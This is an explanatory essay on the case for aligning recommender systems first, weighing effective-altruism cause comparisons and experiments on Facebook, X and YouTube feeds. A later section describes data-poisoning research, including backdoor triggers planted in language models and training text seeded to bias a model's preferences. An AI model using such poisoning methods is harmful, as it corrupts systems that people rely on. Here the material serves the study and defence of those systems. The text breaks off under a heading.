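# Hoang and El Mhamdi's case for aligning recommender systems first

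## The argument for putting recommender systems first

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician and science communicator who runs the YouTube channel Science4All. El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a machine-learning researcher who took his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland. In November 2019 they launched a book in French, *Le fabuleux chantier* ("The fabulous endeavour"), on how to make artificial intelligence "robustly beneficial", by which they mean AI that does good and keeps doing so despite errors, side effects and attacks. They start from software that billions of people already use, the recommender systems of YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms, whereas much writing on AI safety concerns machines that do not exist yet.

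A recommender system chooses and ranks the videos or posts that each user sees. Some such filter is unavoidable. By January 2018, people were uploading 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018). The software learns from users' past behavior, and its owners tune it to increase engagement, the usual word for things they can count, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

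Alignment means making the objective that an AI system pursues match what people want from it. Engagement can differ from what people want. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning and regrets it has sent the system a strong signal of approval. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, in their 2019 essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which also covers Netflix and Twitter, describe engagement metrics as only weakly correlated with what users care about. YouTube's engineers knew a milder form of the problem. Goodrow (2017) recalls in *You know what's cool?* that the company stopped concentrating on the number of views because it thought time spent watching was better evidence that a viewer had enjoyed a video.

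### The book's three theses

Before publishing the book, El Mhamdi and Hoang outlined it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good. They defend three theses: making AI beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and therefore all sorts of talents, from mathematicians to jurists and psychologists, should get the best possible conditions for helping.

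Hoang and El Mhamdi argue that the problem is urgent because the recommenders of Facebook and YouTube were probably the most powerful AIs of the day, since they influenced billions of people daily. They list polarisation, addiction, junk news and mental disorders as side effects. Engineers need not intend any of these. If outrage holds attention, a system that maximises attention will learn to supply outrage, though the evidence on whether deployed platforms do this is mixed. Hoang and El Mhamdi also think that commercial and political incentives rule out slowing AI down much, so effort should go into changing the objectives of the influential systems.

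Aligning existing recommender systems is harder than building a well-behaved system from scratch, since they belong to competing companies. Hoang (2018) concludes from this in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* that a safety measure helps only if it is used in the most powerful algorithms, so it cannot reduce their performance much. Shutting the systems down would also be difficult. Hoang and El Mhamdi point out that stopping YouTube's recommender would require persuading much of the company's board. In EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, El Mhamdi adds that people worry about an AI that nobody can switch off, while millions already cannot turn off their phones.

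The technical half of the book concerns the choice of objective. Its model is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes the state of the world, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. For a recommender, the action is a list of videos and the reward might be minutes watched. Hoang's roadmap splits the design of a better reward into stages: collecting reliable data, inferring the state of the world from it, scoring how desirable that state is, and turning the scores into rewards that the algorithm has no incentive to tamper with. The algorithm then chooses its actions. Each stage has to withstand mistakes and manipulation. An algorithm that makes billions of decisions a day and is right 99.9999% of the time still makes thousands of mistakes a day.

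Hoang suggests scoring desirability by asking people to compare options in pairs. Suppose a person attaches a hidden score θ to each option and picks option *i* over option *j* with probability φ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scored option a chance of about 73%. With enough observed choices, one can estimate the scores. Tournesol, the video-rating platform that Hoang and colleagues built later, also collects comparisons.

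People disagree, however, so there must be a rule for combining their scores. Many theorems in social choice, the theory of voting and collective decisions, show that no rule can satisfy every reasonable condition at once. Hoang responds that the result need only be good enough to avoid catastrophes such as severe misinformation. One candidate is majority judgment, which gives each option the median of its scores. This method still assumes that a 5 from John means the same as a 5 from Jane, and Hoang concedes that this problem needs more work.

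It is also hard to decide which wishes a recommender should serve. Hoang and El Mhamdi distinguish preferences, what we want, from volitions, what we would want to want. They favor "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI should serve, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Vendrov and Nixon adopt a similar target for recommenders. A commenter who works on Netflix's recommender told them that they had no idea how to measure it. Viewers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. The commenter asked what it would reveal about viewers' true preference if Netflix served the documentaries and more people cancelled. The question is fair, and Hoang and El Mhamdi themselves note that there seems to be little research on telling preferences from volitions. Without a way to measure volition,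 nobody could check a platform's claim to serve it.

Hoang and El Mhamdi had planned to call their book "AI kills" because they believed recommenders had contributed to deaths, as a side effect of maximising attention, by spreading anti-vaccination content and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar. They admitted that the title was clickbait. Forum readers warned that it would make the debate confused and political and would attract the wrong readers. The authors agreed and kept only the subtitle.

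### How far YouTube reaches

Much of the argument about influence relies on two figures from YouTube: people watch a billion hours of its videos a day, and 70% of that comes from recommendations. Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, announced the billion hours in February 2017 as a milestone reached the year before. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave the 70% figure on a panel at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2018. Tubefilter reported it as a share of watch time. CBS News' *CES* (2018), covering the same panel, has "more than 75 percent".

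The 70% figure has changed meaning in retelling. El Mhamdi and Hoang apply it to views, and EPFL to videos watched. Hours and views can differ a good deal, since one long video can take up as much time as many short ones. A larger problem is that the figure measures how viewers arrived at a video, not what they would have watched otherwise, so it is much better evidence of the recommender's reach than of its control over what people watch. For example, a fan's click on a favourite channel's new upload on the homepage counts towards the 70%, even though the fan might have searched for the video anyway.

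No newer official share seems to have replaced it, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (2026) still relies on Mohan's 70%. Total viewing has certainly grown. In May 2026 Mohan, by then chief executive, told an investor conference that YouTube had 2 billion viewers a day and more than a billion hours of daily viewing on television screens alone, according to Alphabet's *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2026). The nearest recent figures for the share come from a 2026 study by the marketing firm Metricool, summarised in eMarketer's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential*. It found that 61% of unpaid views came from the Shorts feed of short videos, 11% from subscribers and 9% from search. These figures come from a vendor and again count views rather than watch time, but they also suggest that recommendations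 drive most viewing.

Mohan also said in May that YouTube considers long-term satisfaction, not just near-term watch time, when it recommends videos, but he gave no measurements. If he is right, "maximises watch time" no longer describes the system the book criticised, and the dispute is now about how YouTube measures satisfaction and who can verify it.

The claim that recommenders are the most powerful AIs is also dated. In a later forum comment, Hoang (posting as len.hoang.lnh) argued that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommenders than into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That comparison is now years old, and recommenders and language models are no longer clearly separate. Mohan, for example, credits Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, with improving YouTube's recommendations.

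### The February 2020 post

On 10 February 2020, Hoang built on the book's sense of urgency by ranking the alignment of existing algorithms above every other "cause" in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (Hoang, 2020). The forum uses "cause" to mean a problem one might devote money or a career to. The argument has the following steps.

1. The information people meet shapes their beliefs, preferences and habits. New information technologies, from language and writing to printing and computers, have arguably caused the greatest disruptions in history.
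2. A handful of algorithms now control the flow of information more than all humans combined, and YouTube's recommender controls more of it than any other.
3. Better information processing pays, so algorithms will take over more of this control.
4. These algorithms do not yet pursue what people truly want from them.
5. Public health, animal welfare, critical thinking and the prevention of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) all depend on good information reaching people. An aligned recommender would advance all of them.
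6. Work on today's algorithms is also the most effective way to raise the chance of aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.
7. Aligning today's algorithms is therefore the greatest priority, for people who worry about AGI and for people who do not.

Hoang's examples suggest the benefits more than they measure them. He cites 140,000 deaths from measles in 2018 and supposes that better information could have prevented a tenth of them, which he describes as tens of thousands of lives. The tenth is a guess, and it comes to 14,000 deaths, so reaching tens of thousands would take more than one year.

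One commenter raised a deeper objection to the list of beneficiaries, arguing that the average meat-eater probably does not want videos about animal suffering, and that socialists or libertarians could equally say an aligned recommender would spread their ideas. The objection has force because Hoang complains that recommenders ignore what users want, yet counts among the gains some content that many users have not asked for. He could reply that they would want it on reflection. But that reply depends on volition, which nobody yet knows how to measure, and until it can be measured, somebody has to decide what users would want.

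The post makes two claims that readers often merge. The first is that recommenders matter most in themselves, because of their effects on health, politics and everything else. The second is that work on them is the best preparation for AGI. Hoang held both in 2020. He addresses the post to readers whether or not they fear AGI, and he says in the same month's version of his roadmap that the influence of recommenders has already made alignment urgent. But he also writes in the post that he cares about short-term alignment because he sees it as "the most effective way to increase the probability" of aligning AGI. In the book, Hoang and El Mhamdi likewise treat human-level AI as a serious concern but say that their case for urgency does not depend on it. A broadcast summary, Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), presents superintelligence as one of their major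 worries.

It helps to keep the claims separate because different evidence would refute each one. Recommenders could still be a good training ground if they turned out to do little harm, and they could be doing great damage today even if nothing learned on them applied to AGI.

Hoang gives several reasons, not all technical, for treating recommender systems as a training ground for AGI alignment. An aligned recommender could show more people material about long-term risks. Scientists, engineers and politicians are easier to recruit to a problem they can already see, and he thinks AGI alignment may need thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The research would also give people practice. In a comment to Vendrov and Nixon, he says aligning recommenders may be *harder* than aligning AGI, since people must get the objective right without an AGI's help, and that this makes recommenders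 a "perfect practice playground". He adds that safety researchers tend to imagine designing the AGI themselves, but getting leading companies to agree to align theirs may be just as hard. Trying to persuade YouTube would be a realistic test of this.

### Does the cause come first?

A forum user writing as MichaelStJules replied that Hoang had shown aligning recommender systems was plausibly worth working on and could help other causes. But he said Hoang had not shown it was better than those causes, either by comparing them directly or by putting them on a common scale. Another commenter downvoted the post for the same reason. Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale (how much good a solution would do), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how far extra effort would get).

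On scale, Hoang argued that recommenders affect all other causes, so the problem is at least as large as any of them. On neglectedness, he said that academia and industry largely ignored alignment and that effective altruists neglected short-term alignment. He found tractability the hardest to judge. He wrote that a near-perfect recommender was "way out of reach" and would amount to solving AGI safety, but that many small tweaks could help, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter had already shown some willingness to change.

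The answer on scale fails because a system can affect every cause while making only a small difference to each. Those small differences may add up to more or less than the whole of one big problem, and someone has to estimate the total to find out which.

Vendrov and Nixon had tried the year before. They put use of Facebook, YouTube and Netflix at 2.4 billion hours a day, which comes to 100 million years of human time per year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would make that time 1% better, a gain of a million quality-adjusted life years annually (one such unit is a year of life in full health). They guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on the problem and that another 100 might solve much of it within a few years. For the indirect benefit they borrowed figures from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism: 3 billion life years at stake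 annually from AI, and a 1% cut in that risk from doubling the effort. If solving recommender alignment solved 1–10% of AGI alignment, the cut would be 0.01–0.1%. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale this gives:

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned recommenders, direct effect | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| AI risk, reduced through work on recommenders | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

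80,000 Hours scored climate change 20 and risks from AI 27. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". Vendrov and his co-author also estimated a chance of about 30% that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. In that model, aligned recommenders will arrive anyway once somebody shows that they are practical and profitable, and a small research field might make this happen three years sooner.

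Taken at face value, the scores do not support Hoang's ranking. Going from a million life years to 3 billion adds seven points, so two points represent roughly a factor of ten. The direct effect of recommenders scores four to seven points below AI risk, a factor of a hundred or more. Only the spillover to AGI brings the cause close to the top, and it still scores below AI risk. The estimate therefore supports the training-ground claim more than the claim that recommenders matter most for their direct effect.

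Hoang knew the estimate and disputed it. He thought Vendrov and Nixon had set scale and neglectedness too low. He also thought they had set tractability too high, because content creators adapt to every change in the algorithm and try to exploit it. The first two corrections would raise the estimate and the third would lower it, but he attached no numbers to them. He also told his critics that Vendrov and Nixon's low confidence showed how neglected the subject was. It could equally show that the effects are hard to measure, however many people study them.

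The direct side of the argument depends almost entirely on that 1%. Vendrov and Nixon say the true harm could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller, which would move the score by four points, enough to raise it to the level of AI risk or lower it below climate change. In October 2021 they added a note to the essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

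## What studies of deployed platforms show

Vendrov and Nixon added their note after a comment from Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. Shah had checked the four links the essay gave as evidence of harm. Two led to news articles, which he ignores on principle. Another led to a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. The last was about phones reducing people's ability to think, and he asked why recommenders should be blamed when email could just as easily be the cause. He remained unconvinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

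Shah also doubted that anyone could repair a system without knowing what was wrong with it. Billions of people use these products, so any change has large effects, but without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether those effects will be good or bad. Vendrov replied that over the past year he had come to share this view of the evidence. He still thought some changes would do a lot of good even if recommenders had caused no particular harm, such as ranking posts by what users value on reflection, taking instructions in plain language, or letting researchers inspect the software. Shah described how each of these could backfire. For example, people might use a plain-language interface to look for proof that their political opponents are terrible, and end up more polarised.

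Shah also wrote that even medium-quality data on such a question should outweigh any armchair theory, whatever the data showed. Much more data has appeared since that exchange in 2021, most of it about American politics on Facebook and X (Twitter until July 2023).

### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Hoang cites an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Kramer and two colleagues published the results in 2014. Facebook showed one group fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and another group fewer that contained negative words. The first group then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and the second used slightly fewer negative words. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, or 2% of a typical difference between users.

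Kramer and his colleagues pointed out that on a platform of Facebook's size, even an effect this small would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The case for prioritizing recommenders often relies on the same multiplication of small effects by many users. The argument is fair where small shifts can change a result, as in a close election. It is much weaker for the mental disorders that Hoang and El Mhamdi list among the side effects, because a change of one word per thousand is little evidence about anyone's health. The experiment also measured what people wrote, not how they felt, and it did not test ranking by engagement.

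Facebook had not asked the users for consent, and the study caused a public outcry, which the editorial *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* discusses. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics ran the next large experiments together during the 2020 US election, with consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The change lasted three months and involved more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.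 The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

In a parallel experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but there was no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Another experiment in the project reduced the number of reshared posts and did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the project shows the limits of adjusting feeds to depolarise people.

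These results count against the book's claim about polarisation, at least in its simplest form. They also weaken its claim about junk news, since Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. The fall in time spent supports the idea that ranking keeps people on a platform, but calling that addiction would require different evidence.

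Two features of the Meta experiments limit what they can rule out. First, each participant's feed changed while everyone else's stayed the same. A user with a chronological feed still reads friends, newspapers and politicians who may have spent years learning what the algorithm rewards. If the algorithm harms public debate by changing what people write, an experiment on individual readers will miss most of the harm. Second, participants had already used the algorithmic feed, possibly for years, and its effects may not disappear when somebody switches it off.

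### Experiments on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested that second possibility. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished.

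About 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of political opinions. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the roughly 3,800 participants who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on opinions.

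Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. They still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so they keep seeing the activists' posts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the null result of Guess and colleagues would reveal little about how the algorithm had already affected users. But nobody has yet run an experiment that switches the algorithm on there. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

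The experiment is good evidence for one part of Hoang's argument, that a deployed recommender can change what people believe. It does not support the claim about polarisation, because neither hostility between the parties nor party loyalty changed. Life satisfaction did not change either.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the feed in a more targeted way and did find an effect on hostility. Their browser extension reorders a user's X feed as it loads. A language model scores each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moves posts that show at least four of them. The 1,256 American participants used X normally for three days in the summer of 2024, then spent a week in one of two experiments, each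 with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That is a large effect for one week, but the confidence intervals nearly reach zero, and it is odd that a 91% cut had no larger an effect than a 23% increase. The added posts came from the participant's own political side, which may explain part of this result. Anger also shifted by about five points out of 100 while participants were browsing, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

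The study compared X's ordering of posts with the researchers' own. It showed that hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile, and that a platform could reduce the effect by ranking those posts lower. Finding out whether X's algorithm shows more of them than a neutral ranking would requires an audit.

### What the algorithms promote

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they compared the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown with a baseline, the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in a mixed order.

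The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about it. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18. This is the best evidence for the book's central complaint, that what people engage with differs from what they want. It also suggests that on Twitter this difference mostly involved political tweets.

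Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. They may also have underestimated the algorithm's influence, because it had already helped decide whom the users followed and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds.

It is less clear why the algorithm promotes such material. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This does not fit well with the usual explanation that outrage draws engagement.

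Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that replies are the reason. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 values, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed, and the researchers worked out which values the algorithm boosted. They calculated rank correlations, which run from 1 (the same order of priorities) to −1 (the reverse order).

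Users' values correlated moderately (0.30) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but weakly and negatively (−0.15) with the values the algorithm boosted.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

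People often reply to posts to disagree with them, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm built this way could treat those replies as signs of interest and show people more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. They also have little data on behavior, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

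The table shows that likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, fit users' values fairly well. This contradicts Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with.

The evidence from YouTube, the platform that matters most to Hoang and El Mhamdi, is less favourable to them. Milli and colleagues recount studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that these viewers were looking for the channels, whereas many people had suspected that YouTube's recommender led viewers to extreme videos step by step. In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices. Each account first copied a real person's viewing history, and then some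 accounts followed only YouTube's recommendations while others kept copying the person. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content.

YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so recent audits cannot establish what its recommender did before then. The audits also focus on politics, so they do not measure whether the recommender wastes people's time or spreads bad medical advice.

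### Myanmar

Hoang and El Mhamdi's most serious claim is that AI already kills people. None of the experiments above measured deaths, illness or vaccination, so the claim rests largely on case reports, especially from Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

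A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where most users knew no other internet. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission also said that an independent examination was still needed of how far posts and messages had led to real violence, and it regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in the country. In November 2018, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

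In 2022, Amnesty International went further, arguing from leaked company documents and interviews with Rohingya refugees that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified incitement. The documents show that some Facebook staff believed engagement ranking helped hateful content spread. But the evidence does not include a comparison of how far the anti-Rohingya posts spread with how far they would have spread without the ranking. Facebook also hosted the posts, let people share them, and employed few moderators who could read Burmese, and any of these could have caused much of the damage.

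Shah discusses a podcast in which the interviewer pointed out to Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, that WhatsApp has no recommender and yet also has bad outcomes. Harris agreed and said WhatsApp was causing mass lynchings. Shah thought this undercut Harris's argument, and it does suggest that people can spread deadly rumours without a ranking algorithm. Facebook's algorithm may still have made a terrible situation worse. There is strong evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence, but the book's narrower claim, that Facebook's AI did, remains plausible but unproven.

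### Would a different objective help?

Vendrov's first proposal was to rank by what people value on reflection. Milli and colleagues simulated a simple version by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as before.

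This is close to what Shah feared, since a change that sounds plainly good made people's feeds calmer but more one-sided. Milli and colleagues then tried favoring the less hostile tweet when a user wanted two tweets equally, which greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. However, they had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and nobody used the new feed day to day.

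Another experiment addresses the Netflix commenter's question to Vendrov and Nixon about viewers who ask for documentaries but watch crime shows. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted with one that recommended what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but they considered their time better spent and said they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. These responses are at least a rough measure of volition, although people who say they would return may not do so.

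Platforms will also want to know how such changes affect engagement, since even a small drop could matter to a company that sells advertising. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. Reports differ on the effect of moving hostile posts down. In their 2024 paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

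## Security theorems and the Tournesol platform

A platform that ranked videos by people's considered judgements would still need a way to verify that the judgements came from real people. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Someone who controls thousands of fake accounts can use them to like and share whatever they want promoted, and a recommender that learns from likes may then promote it. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting a learning system with false or malicious training data.

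*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), which El Mhamdi co-authored, states that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted." The paper introduces Tournesol, a non-profit platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to say which should be recommended more widely. The case for building the platform depends on theorems about how much damage liars can do.

### Why lies are hard to average out

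*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, including Hoang, 2022) argues that a large model that learns from the public cannot be both highly accurate and secure. At each step of training, every contributor's data implies a correction to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Each correction is a list with one entry per parameter, and the training procedure averages these lists and applies the result. A liar can submit data that implies a false correction, so secure training seems to require a way to estimate the honest average when some of the lists are false.

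In the simplest learning task, the best model is the average of what people submit. A method that secured every learning task would have to secure this one too.

The paper then proves a limit on estimating averages. Suppose N people each submit a list of d numbers, f of them lie, and every list lies within a distance Δ of zero. No method can guarantee an error smaller than

f / (N − f) × Δ.

To prove this, suppose that 999 people submit the same list, at distance Δ from zero, and one person submits its exact opposite. If that one person is lying, the honest average is the list the 999 submitted. If that person is honest and one of the 999 is lying, the honest average is 2Δ/999 away from that list. The data are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same answer to both, and that answer must be wrong by at least Δ/999 in one of them.

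When honest people disagree a lot, their lists are far apart, so Δ is large and a liar's list is harder to spot. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. If one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, Δ is about a million and the error about a thousand. That error is only 0.1% of Δ, and the typical error per parameter is 0.001 whether the model has a hundred parameters or a trillion. They report the squared error, 10⁶, which sounds much larger.

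A small relative error can still ruin training. If honest corrections mostly cancel out, their average may be much smaller than any one of them, and the liars' contribution can outweigh it. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) proves a result of this kind for linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest learning methods. In a model with many parameters, each honest example pushes in an almost random direction and contributes little towards the right answer, while an attacker can aim every false example at the same target. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the theorem applies to models with more than about 1.7 million parameters. Attackers can then choose any model and supply data that would make training stop there, even if the trainer uses either of two standard defences that limit each example's influence.

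Hoang's theorem assumes that honest data have no preferred direction, which is unrealistic for text or images, and that attackers fully control what they submit. The worst-case bound on averages rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of contributors, but real contributors may be much easier to deal with. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that learning can be made secure when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of similar data, but they think people's language and tastes differ too much for this to help.

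### What poisoning experiments found

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

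This strongly supports distrusting uncontrolled data, since adding more than twenty times as much clean text did not dilute the attack. It does not show that damage grows with model size, because the attack worked about equally well on small and large models. The models also behaved normally without the phrase, whereas the theorem concerns error in the model as a whole.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) come closer to testing the theorem's claim in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed C × εᵃ, and both C and a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as ε falls, so larger models may not be worse off when only a trace of the data is bad. Halder and colleagues also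 corrupted a larger share of the data than researchers studying targeted attacks do.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ask whether planted text would reach a model. They estimate from simulations that an attacker posting comments on websites could get text into training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages, after the usual filters. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large public dataset.

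They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, models of every size became about 20 percentage points more likely to prefer the favoured company. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. The largest model had trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, and therefore on twenty times as much poison, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Further training on clean example conversations removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the largest.

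The authors' premise therefore holds up better than their claim about size. But all three teams studied language models, so their results do not show how easily someone could poison YouTube's recommender.

### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, certifying the people who supply data and building large, secure databases of human judgements. Tournesol attempts both. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. Optional sliders cover nine other qualities, including "reliable and not misleading" and "entertaining and relaxing".

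Since September 2023, an open-source procedure called Solidago has turned the comparisons into one score per video. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure's six steps in *Solidago*.

1. Trust. Users with an email address at a trusted domain, such as the World Health Organization's, get a trust score of 1. Free email providers do not qualify, because anyone can open many accounts there. Other users gain trust when someone who already has it vouches for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person passes on about 0.13.
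2. Voting rights. Trusted users vote with their trust score. Untrusted users also get a vote, but Solidago caps the extra voting power it hands out on each video at 2 plus a tenth of the raters' total trust. Ratings that a user keeps private count half.
3. Individual scores. Solidago works out scores for each user separately, with a formula explained below.
4. A common scale. Some people push the slider to the end and others barely move it. Solidago takes up to 100 of the most active trusted users as a reference and adjusts everyone else's scores to theirs, using videos that both have rated. This addresses Hoang's earlier worry that a 5 from John may not mean the same as a 5 from Jane. Solidago then shifts the scores so that about 15% of rated videos fall below zero, the default for an unrated video, because people mostly rate videos they like.
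5. Aggregation. Solidago combines the users' scores for each video with a rule that limits how far any one vote can move the result.
6. Display. Solidago converts the result x to 100x/√(1 + x²), which always lies between −100 and 100.

The formula in the third step extends the comparison model from Hoang's roadmap, which handles only a choice between two options, to answers on a slider. Suppose a user gives an answer r between −10 (the first video is far better) and 10 (the second is far better). Let θ be the score of a video and t the first video's score minus the second's. Solidago chooses the scores that minimise

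0.01 × Σ θ² + Σ [ln(sinh(t)/t) + r × t/10].

The first sum covers the videos the user has rated and keeps their scores from growing without limit. The second covers the user's comparisons and is smallest when the gaps between scores match the answers. If a user makes only one comparison, an answer of −5 gives a gap of about 1.7 points, and an answer of −10 gives a gap of about 10.

### A worked example

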